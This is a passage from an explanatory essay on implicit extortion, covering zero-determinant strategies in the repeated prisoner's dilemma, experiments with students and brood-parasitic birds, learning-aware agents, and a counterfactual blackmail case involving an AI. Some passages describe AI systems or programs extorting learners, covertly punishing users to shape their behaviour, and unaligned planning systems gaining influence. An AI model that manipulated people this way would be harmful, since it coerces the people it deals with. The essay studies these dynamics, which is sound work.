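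But M's fixed strategy can be to punish every refusal. Low swap regret prevents M from getting more than $100 a day, but not from getting $100. A learner that always pays an extorter can therefore count as non-manipulable in this literature.

Several learners together are harder to protect. Collina and colleagues show that a group of learners can be manipulable even if each has no swap regret. Their methods for solving this require computing an equilibrium in every round, and they show that no efficient method exists unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) considers players with limited budgets. Such a learner can't guarantee low regret against every opponent, but the paper gives an efficient method that still limits the optimizer to a version of the Stackelberg value adjusted for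 budgets.

M may also have trouble finding its best strategy. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that an optimizer can discover its Stackelberg strategy by playing against a no-regret learner, but that this can take exponentially many rounds. In one family of games, the search is fast against learners with no swap regret and exponentially slow against learners that follow past totals. For the daily demand, M only has to find out how much harm makes T pay. In a complicated market, M might run out of money before it finds its best strategy.

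### Does extortion shift influence?

Christiano did not consider implicit extortion an existential risk. He expected it to divert resources into conflict, as other disputes do, but thought this should "wash out in the long run". He reasoned that every agent can extort others, so extortion doesn't seem to shift influence from some agents to others.

A commenter on *Implicit extortion* questioned the claim that every agent can carry out implicit extortion. Carrying it out seems to require thinking about consequences over roughly the same period as avoiding it, so if simple learners can't avoid it, they presumably can't carry it out either. The commenter saw two ways influence could shift. If people could build only short-sighted learners, short-term values would gain influence at the expense of long-term ones. If people could also build AI systems that plan far ahead, but could align only the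 short-sighted ones, the unaligned systems would gain influence.

Christiano replied that the extorters could be humans, systems trained to imitate humans, or learners whose reward encourages extortion. He agreed that short-sighted learning could shift values, but didn't think this had much to do with extortion in particular. He also accepted the point about unaligned systems. He still thought the shift mattered less than the extra conflict, and guessed that the shift might even be beneficial, since he considered agents trained by reward relatively hard to align. He offered to weaken his claim that the effect should wash out, saying instead that it "doesn't seem to have a big effect".

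The figures support the commenter's claim about who can extort. If M were a simple learner like T, it would soon learn to stop attacking after a refusal, because attacking costs it $500 that day and doing nothing costs it nothing. The learners that are easiest to extort are therefore unlikely to become extorters.

Whether the shift of money from T to M matters less than the losses from conflict depends partly on how often T refuses. Over 100 requests with a refusal rate of ε = 0.1, T loses $10,500 and M gains $4,000, so the attacks destroy $6,500. At ε = 0.01, T loses $10,050 and M gains $9,400, so the attacks destroy only $650. As T learns to avoid punishment by refusing less often, conflict destroys less money and more of what T loses goes to M.

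## What does the mathematics of the repeated prisoner's dilemma show?

Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can't send messages, and each sees only what the other did in earlier rounds. Press and Dyson (*Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, 2012) proved that one player can still secure the larger share of the gains from cooperation. An opponent who only tries to raise its own payoff will end up helping the first player do this. Later authors, including Chen and Fu (*Outlearning extortioners*, 2023), call this an implicit form of extortion.

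In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Here M is the player who extorts and T is the opponent. These are the usual payoffs:

| | T cooperates | T defects |
|---|---|---|
| M cooperates | 3 each | M gets 0, T gets 5 |
| M defects | M gets 5, T gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores more in that round by defecting (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game gives them a way to avoid this, because each can make its cooperation depend on what the other has done.

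Press and Dyson considered strategies that remember only the last round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. We list M's probabilities in this order: both cooperated, only M cooperated, only T cooperated, neither cooperated. Tit for tat is then 1, 0, 1, 0.

A longer memory would not help T against an M of this kind. M's next move depends only on the last round, so T's use of older rounds has the same effect as some random variation in T's play. Press and Dyson proved that for any longer-memory strategy T uses, some strategy based only on the last round would give the same average payoffs.

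### How one player can force a relation between the payoffs

Let p₁ to p₄ be M's four probabilities and q₁ to q₄ be T's. Together they determine how likely each outcome is to follow each other outcome. After mutual cooperation, for example, another round of mutual cooperation follows with probability p₁q₁. Over a long game, the four outcomes normally settle into fixed shares of the rounds, v₁ to v₄, and the average payoffs are:

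- M's average = 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄
- T's average = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄

The proof uses determinants. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers.

1. Press and Dyson put the sixteen probabilities of moving from one outcome to another in a table with four rows and four columns, and subtracted 1 from each entry on the diagonal. By a standard result of linear algebra, any weighted sum of v₁ to v₄ is then proportional to the determinant of this table with the weights in place of its last column. If the weights are T's payoffs, the determinant gives T's average, up to a common factor.
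2. Adding one column to another doesn't change a determinant. The first column contains the chances of moving to mutual cooperation, and the second the chances of moving to a round in which only M cooperates. Their sum is the chance that M cooperates next, which doesn't depend on T. After the addition, the second column is p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄, and M alone controls it.
3. A determinant is zero if two of its columns are the same. Suppose M wants α × (M's average) + β × (T's average) + γ to equal zero. The last column then contains the same combination of the two players' payoffs in each outcome. If M chooses its probabilities so that the second column matches the last, the determinant is zero and the relation holds, whatever T does.

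This is why Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant, or ZD, strategies. M can't force every relation, because its four probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1. For example, M can't fix its own average.

The proof has a small gap because Press and Dyson turn proportions into averages by dividing by a second determinant, which can also be zero. Shulman noted in the discussion under his 2012 post, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, that this happens when both players use tit for tat. A simpler argument avoids the division.

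### Extortion with a factor of three

Either player can guarantee itself an average of at least 1 by always defecting, and we call whatever it gets above 1 its surplus. If M wants its surplus to be three times T's, it can use Press and Dyson's example strategy, 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0. The table shows where these numbers come from.

| Last round | M's surplus | T's surplus | M's surplus minus 3 × T's | M cooperates next with probability |
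|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only M cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only T cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To set its probability of cooperating, M starts with 1 if it cooperated last time and 0 if it defected, then adjusts by one twenty-sixth of the number in the fourth column. The adjustment raises the probability when M's surplus is more than three times T's and lowers it when M's surplus is less than that. Any divisor of 13 or more would give the same three-to-one relation, but a smaller one would make the probability in the second row negative.

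The simpler proof adds up these adjustments. M's probability of cooperating must stay between 0 and 1, so over any number of rounds the adjustments can't add up to more than 1 in either direction. The expected total of the fourth column therefore stays within 26 points of zero, and its average per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. After 1,000 rounds of our example, the expected average is at most 0.026 points from zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, gave a proof along these lines. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proved that the fixed bound on the total holds whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent varies its play so that the averages never settle.

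T can't escape by changing its strategy quickly either, because M responds to each round in the same way however T chose its move.

We can check the relation for a T that always cooperates, in which case only the first and third rows occur. M goes from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so on average it cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and defects in four. T's average is 7/11 × 3 = 21/11, or about 1.91. M's is 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Their surpluses are 10/11 and 30/11, a ratio of one to three.

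| What T does | T's average | M's average | T's surplus | M's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 1.52 | 2.56 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

T and M both get the most when T always cooperates. Even then, M defects in more than a third of the rounds, because that is how it gets a larger share than T.

M can choose a higher factor, but then T has less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 10, a fully cooperative T would get about 1.31 and M about 4.13. As the factor grows without limit, M's best possible average approaches 4⅓ and T's approaches 1, which T could get by defecting.

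### Fixing T's payoff

M can also use a ZD strategy to hold T's average at any level from 1 to 3. For example, the strategy 2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3 gives T an average of 2. If T always cooperates, M cooperates two-thirds of the time and T gets 2/3 × 3 = 2. If T always defects, M cooperates a quarter of the time and T gets 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1, which is also 2.

Press and Dyson pointed out that M could switch between such strategies to reward whatever it likes, such as an arbitrary property of T's last 1,000 moves. This is similar to the hidden smear campaign. M could keep T's average score near 3 while T leaves its product alone, and near 1 after T changes it. T would learn to leave the product alone, even though the product has nothing to do with the game. M would have to switch slowly, though, because an average takes many rounds to show.

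### Climbing one's own payoff, and having a theory of mind

Press and Dyson distinguished two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff, and may be very good at this, but doesn't consider why M plays as it does. The simple learners in the previous section are evolutionary in this sense. A player with a "theory of mind" thinks of M as having a strategy that M might change in response to what T does.

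If T is an evolutionary player, it faces no dilemma. M has tied the two payoffs together, so every change that raises T's payoff also raises M's. In one numerical experiment, Press and Dyson had M use a factor of 5 while T made small changes that raised its own average. They repeated this with ten different assumptions about which changes came most easily to T. In every run, T ended up with about 1.59 and M with about 3.94, the most either can get with this factor.

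Press and Dyson expected this to hold generally but didn't prove it. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) reports that Chen and Zinger later proved it for a subset of prisoner's dilemmas, and extends the proof to games in which later rounds count for less. For the payoffs used here, the extended proof covers games in which each round counts for more than half as much as the one before. T's strategy may take many different routes, but T always ends up cooperating in every round.

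For a player with a theory of mind, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, neither player gets anything. Here M proposes the three-to-one division, and T can reject it by defecting until M offers something better.

Suppose T refuses for 100 rounds. Compared with complying, T loses about 91 points and M loses about 273. If M then gives in and offers an equal split, T gets 3 points per round instead of 1.91, so it recovers its loss in 84 rounds. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which people held back some of their cooperation. T also has to notice the extortion, and *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*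 (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for doing so.

Shulman suggested describing this without a theory of mind, by treating T's whole plan as a single strategy with a very long memory, such as "refuse for 100 rounds, then cooperate if M has become fairer." The proof that a longer memory doesn't help T doesn't apply here, because it assumes that M never changes its strategy, and T's plan can work only if M changes.

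### When M has gone to lunch

Press and Dyson advise that M can leave its strategy running unattended if T is evolutionary. If T has a theory of mind, they advise M to watch for signs that T is refusing, so that M can lower its extortion factor if necessary.

However, resisting is futile for T if M has already fixed its strategy and won't revise it. T loses 0.91 per round by refusing. M loses three times as much, but won't respond by making a better offer. Having a theory of mind therefore no longer helps T, whose best response to the fixed strategy is to cooperate fully, just as an evolutionary player would.

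T can also be the one to commit itself. Chen and Fu studied "unbending" strategies, with which T stays put while M looks for the factor that brings it the most. In one of their examples, T uses a generous ZD strategy, under which T always falls short of 3 by twice as much as M does. M then gets less the more it demands:

| M's extortion factor | M's average | T's average |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
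| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An M that tries to raise its own payoff will therefore reduce its factor towards 1, which gives an equal split. This works only while M is still adjusting its factor. If M has permanently settled on a factor of 3, the unbending T gets 1.40 instead of the 1.91 it could have had by cooperating fully. If both sides have fixed their strategies, neither can learn from its losses.

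Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated two populations, hosts and the symbionts living inside them, and found a similar advantage for whichever side evolved more slowly. When both evolved at the same speed, neither extorted the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortionate strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

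### Two extorters, and larger populations

Two extorters do badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero, so each player gets 1. This also follows from the fourth probability in M's strategy, which is 0. An extorter never cooperates right after a round of mutual defection, so two extorters eventually stop cooperating for good.

This limits extortion within a single population, because if extorters do well, other players copy them and extorters then meet each other more often. In simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extorters did well only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with the payoffs used. In a small population, lowering an opponent's payoff does much to put a player ahead of the rest.

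In larger populations, extorters lost to "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move. Two players who use it return to cooperation soon after a mistake. It does badly in a population of players who always defect, because it keeps trying to cooperate and they keep exploiting it. Extorters can help it spread in such a population. They do no worse than the surrounding defectors, so they can spread by chance, and unlike the defectors they reward cooperation. Once extorters are common, cooperative strategies can replace them.

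Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, simulated evolving populations with and without extortionate strategies. Without these strategies, average payoffs were lower at every population size tested, and large populations almost never became cooperative. When extorters could arise, large populations tended to move on to generous strategies, which never outscore their opponent.

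Chen and Fu showed that an extorter can score less than even a single opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift if the players' combined payoff is lower when only one cooperates than when both defect. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an extortion factor of 2, the extorter averages about −0.45 and its opponent about −0.23. The extorter still keeps its surplus at twice its opponent's, but both surpluses are negative, so it loses twice as much.

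### Winning matches and scoring points

Some writers took the 2012 result to mean that selfishness beats tit for tat after all. Shulman called the result astounding but argued that this reading was wrong. Tit for tat became famous for earning the most total points over many matches with different opponents, though it never finishes a single match ahead by more than a negligible amount. It does well because it and its opponents often cooperate throughout and both score highly. An extorter can outscore its opponent even when both score poorly.

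Shulman cited a tournament of about twenty strategies run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. An extorter with a factor of 2 won more matches than any strategy except always defecting, but came second to last in total points, ahead only of always defecting. A generous ZD strategy did very slightly better than a forgiving version of tit for tat, which in turn beat tit for tat itself by about five percentage points.

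Shulman also noted that a player using tit for tat doesn't give in to an extorter. The two end up defecting against each other, much as if the tit-for-tat player had rejected an unfair ultimatum, and that player starts cooperating again as soon as the extorter does.

So the result is mainly about one extorter facing one opponent that keeps adapting. *Implicit extortion* describes the same situation, where M needs T's payments and doesn't care how it would do in a tournament.

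### Where the model departs from Christiano's

Christiano's M also forces a linear relation between its average payoff and T's, though a simpler one. Every day ends either with T paying or with an attack, so the two averages must lie on a straight line between those two outcomes. For each dollar T saves by paying more often, M gains $12. The important difference between the two relations is where the line begins.

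| | Prisoner's dilemma, factor 3 | Daily demand |
|---|---|---|
| T always complies | T 1.91, M 3.73 | T −$100, M +$100 |
| T always refuses | T 1, M 1 | T −$150, M −$500 |
| M doesn't try to influence T, and each does what is best for it that day | T 1, M 1 | T $0, M $0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, M gains by punishing T, because defecting earns M 1 instead of 0 if T defects and 5 instead of 3 if T cooperates. M also collects its extra share by defecting, so it sometimes defects even when T complies fully. In the daily demand, by contrast, the payment and the attack are separate, and M loses $500 whenever it attacks.

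T's position also differs from its position in the daily demand, where T is worse off than if M had left it alone, whether T pays or refuses. In the prisoner's dilemma, T can always get 1 by defecting, and it does better than that by complying. If mutual defection is the default, the arrangement fails Armstrong's condition that surrender must leave the victim worse off than the default, and is closer to a very hard bargain over the gains from cooperation. It looks more like extortion compared with the 3 that T would get from an equal split.

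The model also assumes that T has to keep playing. M's strategy relies on later rounds to correct earlier ones, and T could prevent this by leaving while it is ahead. If M cooperates in the opening round, T can defect, collect 5 points and leave. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proved that if T can leave after any round and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, M can't force any relation that involves only the two total payoffs. M can still force relations that also involve the expected number of rounds, but only by cooperating with the same probability in every round, so it can no longer reward or punish T. Leaving wouldn't protect T from Christiano's M, who can launch a cyberattack even if T refuses to deal with it.

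M's own losses also affect how long it can keep its strategy running. If T always refuses in the prisoner's dilemma, M gets 1 per round, the same as if it had never tried to extort anyone, so it can continue indefinitely. In the daily demand, the same commitment would cost M $15,000 over thirty days of refusals.

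## How have people, animals and learning programs responded?

By Press and Dyson's reasoning, an opponent who only tries to raise its own score should end up cooperating fully with an extorter. In late 2013, Hilbe and colleagues tested this on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student sat behind a partition and played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. The experimenters didn't tell the students how long the game would last, or whether the opponent was a person or a program. The payoffs were the usual ones at ten cents a point, so mutual cooperation earned each side 30 cents and mutual defection 10 cents, as restated in a reanalysis of the data, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

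The program used one of four ZD strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The harsher extortionate strategy claimed a surplus three times the student's, like the example in the previous section. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played but less than the generous programs. The harsher extorter averaged 19.2 cents a round, and the students playing it averaged about 12.8 cents. The most generous program averaged 23.7 cents, and its students about 28 cents. If the students had cooperated fully with the harsher extorter, it would have averaged about 37 cents and they about 19.

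Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the harsher extortionate program lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. But a student who refused throughout gave up only a little over €5, so the stakes were small.

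More than half of the participants said afterwards that they had cared about equality, and Hilbe and colleagues concluded that many had been willing to accept a lower payoff to oppose an unfair division. Students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as unpredictable and offered similar incentives. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that 60 rounds were too few for students to learn that cooperating would raise their payoff.

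Some of the refusals may not have involved any judgement about fairness. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it defected. A student who merely copied an extortionate program's last move, as tit for tat does, would eventually get stuck in mutual defection, even without noticing that the program was taking a larger share.

### When people know they are playing a program

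In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and changed two things. They told half of the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and told the other half only that their opponent was fixed. They also compared games of about 60 rounds with games of about 500. Each program used either the harsher extortionate strategy or the most generous strategy from the earlier experiment.

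| What students knew about the opponent | Rounds | Cooperation with the extorter over time | Which program scored more |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a program | 500 | Rose | Extortionate (2.94 points to 2.26) |
| It was a program | 60 | No clear trend | No significant difference |
| It was fixed | 500 | Fell | Generous |
| It was fixed | 60 | No clear trend | Generous |

In the long games where students knew they were playing a program, they cooperated with the extorter in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extorter averaged 3.13 points, more than the 3 it would have got if both sides had always cooperated. The three-to-one relation implies that its opponents averaged about 1.7. Most of these students cooperated most of the time, but even at the end some refused to or hadn't learned that it would raise their scores.

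Knowing about the program removed two possible reasons to refuse. Wang and colleagues emphasised the first, fairness, which people may not expect from a machine. The second is the hope of a better offer, which a student who knows that the program is fixed can't win by refusing. In the terms used earlier, the harm is policy-independent, at least for the length of the game. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues left open whether people would also give in to a person who followed a fixed strategy.

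Playing for longer was not enough to make people comply. Among students who didn't know they were playing a program, cooperation with the extorter fell over the 500 rounds.

### When people do the extorting

A program keeps to its extortion strategy however often a student refuses to give in, but a person might abandon it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had pairs of students play each other for 49 rounds. In some pairs, only one student could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead, and both knew which student it was. In others, either student could win the bonus, and the rest had no bonus.

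Without a bonus, students cooperated in 55% of rounds and earned 23.1 cents a round, and none seemed to be extorting. With a bonus available, they cooperated in 35% of rounds and earned about 19 cents a round. When only one student in each pair could win the bonus, ten out of 18 did.

The targets partly complied and partly resisted. They could have earned more by cooperating fully, but they often responded to a defection by defecting. This did not make the extorters more cooperative in the last 19 rounds, and where only one student could win the bonus, extorters mostly became less cooperative. The extorters had good reason not to give in, because the whole game, at 19 cents a round, was worth about €9.30, less than the bonus. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than the generous players in groups without a bonus.

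This evidence is limited because Becks and Milinski found only 19 players who fitted the pattern of extortion, and they classified players by their conduct during the game. Where both students could win the bonus, the payoffs only approximately matched the theory of extortion.

An extorter can also increase what a partner loses by refusing. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment in which one student in each group played the prisoner's dilemma with two partners at once. In 29 of the 46 groups, this student could replace one partner every ten rounds with another student, who had been idle and earning nothing. The students couldn't talk, so nobody could state a threat, but they knew the rules and saw everyone's decisions.

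Thirteen of the 29 students with this power became extorters by the researchers' criteria, compared with one of the 17 without it. Most of the extorters' partners complied. On average, the partners cooperated in 59% of rounds, while the extorters cooperated in 37%. The partners earned 16.1 cents per interaction, compared with 22.1 cents for the partners of non-extorters. Extorters earned 27.1 cents, 5 cents more than non-extorters with the same power. A few partners resisted, but the extorters usually replaced them soon, and many of the replaced students seem to have regretted their early choices.

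Extortion was easier here than in the daily demand because replacing a partner cost nothing, while each cyberattack costs M $500. Extortion may not account for all of the extra 5 cents, since the students chose whether to extort, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

Extortion may also work between groups. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experimental game in which representatives of several groups contribute towards a shared target. The researchers expected voters to favour representatives who held back their own contributions and got the others to make up the difference.

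### How much of the record the target can see

In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff in repeated social dilemmas*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) studied a game in which only one of the two players can extort. The target does best by cooperating as long as the other player cooperates more than a quarter of the time, so the other player can defect fairly often and the target still has reason to cooperate.

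Players met a new partner each round, and the researchers varied how much of the partner's record the target could see. Some targets saw only what the partner had done in the previous round. Others saw how often the partner had cooperated across all previous rounds.

When targets saw the whole record, ten of the 29 potential extorters earned more than they would have from constant mutual cooperation. When players instead had to submit their strategies in advance, 17 of 29 did. When targets saw only the last move, none of the potential extorters did in either version.

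Seeing more of the record made targets easier to extort. A target that sees its partners' cooperation rates can accept a partner who cooperates 75% of the time and refuse one who cooperates 20% of the time. If it sees only one defection, it can't tell whether the partner cooperates 75% of the time or always defects. If targets who saw only that excused every defection, their partners would do best to defect every time.

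### Birds that wreck nests

Cuckoos and cowbirds are parasites that lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, called hosts. Some hosts throw the foreign eggs out, but many accept them and raise the chicks, even when the eggs look nothing like the hosts' own. In 1979, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that hosts may accept the eggs because the parasites wreck the nests of hosts that don't. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. It fits the pattern of implicit extortion, with the parasite as M, the host as T, and raising the chick as the target action.

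The first experimental support came from great spotted cuckoos, which lay their eggs in magpies' nests. In 1995, Soler and colleagues found that nests suffered more predation after researchers removed the cuckoo's egg, as Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022) recount in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*. Soler said the result surprised his team, which had never seen cuckoos prey on nests. Researchers looked for the same behaviour in great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan but didn't find it, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*.

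*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance of parasitic eggs* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007) describes a more controlled test on prothonotary warblers in Illinois. The researchers put nest boxes on greased poles to keep other predators out, and controlled whether cowbirds could get in.

| What the researchers did | Nests | Share wrecked |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the cowbird egg and let cowbirds return | 46 | 56% |
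| Let cowbirds in, but they laid no egg | 72 | 20% |
| Left the cowbird egg in place and let cowbirds return | 32 | 6% |
| Removed the cowbird egg and then kept cowbirds out | 16 | 0% |
| Kept cowbirds out from the start | 16 | 0% |

The last two rows are strong evidence that cowbirds did the damage. If the disturbance had made the warblers abandon or destroy their own eggs, the nests in the fourth row should have failed too. When cowbirds could return, warblers raised 60% fewer young if the researchers removed the cowbird egg than if they left it. By this measure, a warbler does better by accepting the egg.

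But the researchers removed the cowbird eggs in this experiment, and warblers themselves accept them. The experiment measures how much a warbler would lose by refusing, but doesn't show that this loss is why they accept eggs. Hoover and Robinson also followed only one nesting attempt per pair, so they couldn't measure the effect over a whole season.

Wrecking a nest may also benefit the cowbird directly, by making the host build a new nest that the cowbird can lay in. Biologists call this "farming". Cowbirds laid eggs in 85% of the warblers' replacement nests for which there were records, compared with 36% of other nests from the same period. A farming cowbird gains even if no host changes its behaviour, so its attacks, unlike M's cyberattacks, aren't purely a way of influencing hosts.

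Farming could explain why 20% of the nests in the second row were wrecked. The higher rate in the first row, 56%, suggests that cowbirds also respond to losing their eggs, but the comparison is imperfect because cowbirds may never have found some of the nests in the second row.

### The dispute over cowbirds

Turner and colleagues examined 22 years of records on dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, another species that accepts cowbird eggs. Researchers there had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. The nests with the eggs removed did better than the others, the opposite of what the mafia hypothesis predicts.

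The juncos also had little to gain by complying. Only five of the 46 nests where the cowbird egg remained had any surviving junco chicks. Retaliation can't make acceptance worthwhile if a host that accepts the egg already loses nearly all its young. Hoover and Robinson had made the same point about some of the cowbird's smallest hosts.

The junco records didn't come from an experiment designed to test retaliation, and they included no comparison nests from which researchers had removed a junco egg. They also contained six cases that might have involved cowbird attacks, some at nests where nobody had removed an egg. Turner and colleagues suggested that retaliation may be limited to certain places or even to individual cowbirds. Juncos and cowbirds had shared this site for only about 50 years, which may have been too short for retaliation to evolve there. The only experimental evidence of cowbird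 retaliation that Turner and colleagues knew of came from the warblers.

### How retaliation could evolve

Critics of Zahavi's hypothesis raised a problem that also applies to M's $500 attacks. Retaliation takes time and effort, and it can't save the parasite's egg, which the host has already thrown out. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* addresses this problem with a model in which hosts can change their behaviour after an attack. In the model, retaliation benefits the parasite's later chicks if the host accepts the next egg.

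Retaliation benefits parasites only if hosts adjust to it, but in the model, hosts benefit from being able to adjust only if many parasites already retaliate. This makes it hard to explain how retaliation could start.

Individual birds may adjust their behavior in response to retaliation. *Change in host rejection behavior mediated by the predatory behavior of its brood parasite* (Soler and colleagues, 1999) examines this in magpies, and *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance of avian brood parasites* (Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) cites experimental evidence that retaliation can lead hosts to accept a parasite's eggs.

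In the models that Abou Chakra and colleagues review, hosts should accept a parasite's egg when retaliation is likely, and both sides' behaviour can cycle. Retaliation spreads when many hosts reject eggs. Parasites would never need to retaliate if every host accepted eggs from the start, and retaliation would gain them only the benefits of farming if every host kept rejecting eggs however often it lost its nest.

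A population of stubborn hosts could therefore make retaliation useless, but until then each stubborn host would lose its nest. "Neither party can outsmart the other on a permanent basis," Arne Traulsen of the Max Planck Institute in Plön said of the result in a press release, *Host birds only tolerate parasitic cuckoo eggs in their nests when they fear retaliation* (2016).

Christiano gave the example of using a second antibiotic to wipe out bacteria that resist the first. The population "complies" although no bacterium learns anything. Doctors would treat a resistant infection anyway for the patient's sake, so this isn't a pure case of extortion. But Christiano added that wiping out resistant strains would be worthwhile for humanity even if the second antibiotic's side effects were much worse than the infection. Treatment would then leave the patient worse off, and its only purpose would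 be to keep resistance rare, just as M attacks only to keep T paying. He doubted that people could coordinate well enough to do this, and he offered the case as an illustration, without data.

### Programs that take others' learning into account

A simple learner makes a poor extorter because it overlooks the later payments that an attack can bring. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes "learning-aware" agents, which could overcome this problem, and contrasts them with "naive" ones. A naive agent considers only the current game when it acts, and adjusts its policy between games without allowing for others' learning. A learning-aware agent sees a long series of games, during which the naive agents change, and learns to maximise its total reward across them all. It aims to shape the others' learning to its own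 advantage.

If M were learning-aware, it could connect today's attack with payments that T makes much later. This is hard because learners usually adjust their policies after a whole batch of games. Suppose T plays 100 games with M in parallel and then updates its policy once, using all the results. One attack has only a small effect on that update, but the updated policy then applies to all 100 games in the next batch. If M looks only at the game in which it attacked, it sees a loss of $500 and almost no benefit, so it has to add up the small gains across all 100 later games to tell whether the attack was worthwhile.

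Meulemans and colleagues' method does this by crediting each action with later rewards from the whole batch and giving the current game correspondingly less weight. They report that two earlier approaches gave the current game too much weight, so the agents failed to account for how their actions affected others' learning.

In simulations, agents trained with the new method cooperated and earned high rewards in standard social dilemmas, including one that required coordination over longer sequences of actions. Earlier researchers had also found that adding one learning-aware agent to a group of naive learners often left everyone better off than mutual defection would. These gains don't rule out extortion, since a target that complies with a ZD extorter also does better than under mutual defection.

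Two learning-aware agents can do better than two fixed extorters, who end up permanently defecting against each other. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues found that certain forms of learning awareness could lead agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a result Meulemans and colleagues called surprising.

### Does it matter who is behind the harm?

Among these experiments, only the one by Wang and colleagues varied what targets knew about their opponent. It compared a known program with an opponent that might have been a person. It didn't compare a manipulator with an impersonal process that causes the same harm, though the target of a hidden smear campaign would need to tell the two apart.

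Knowing who was responsible didn't reliably lead people to refuse. Most partners who could be replaced gave in, even though they knew who could replace them. Students who knew they were playing a program complied more than those who didn't. Christiano thought that vindictiveness helps people resist extortion, but only when they recognise it. He imagined a social network that subtly punishes users for staying away, for example by changing how much attention others give them. Users could learn to visit regularly without suspecting a manipulator.

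Refusing seldom made an extorter behave better, either. The programs couldn't change, the students competing for a bonus didn't relent, and those who could replace their partners did so. The game that D'Arcangelo and colleagues studied gives some evidence that expecting a refusal can deter extortion. When players submitted their strategies in advance, 48% of those who could have tried to extort chose to cooperate every time if targets saw only the last move, compared with 24% if targets saw the whole record. When players chose round by round, the difference was smaller, 26% against 14%, and could have been due to chance.

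## When does causal decision theory pay, and when does it refuse?

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the effects of an act, so an agent that follows it refuses an extorter only if refusing will cause enough good to make up for the harm. If there is just one demand, refusing usually won't cause enough good.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* illustrates this with a case called counterfactual blackmail. An AI agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who is honest and very good at predicting AI systems gets its source code and writes a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if quite sure the agent will pay.

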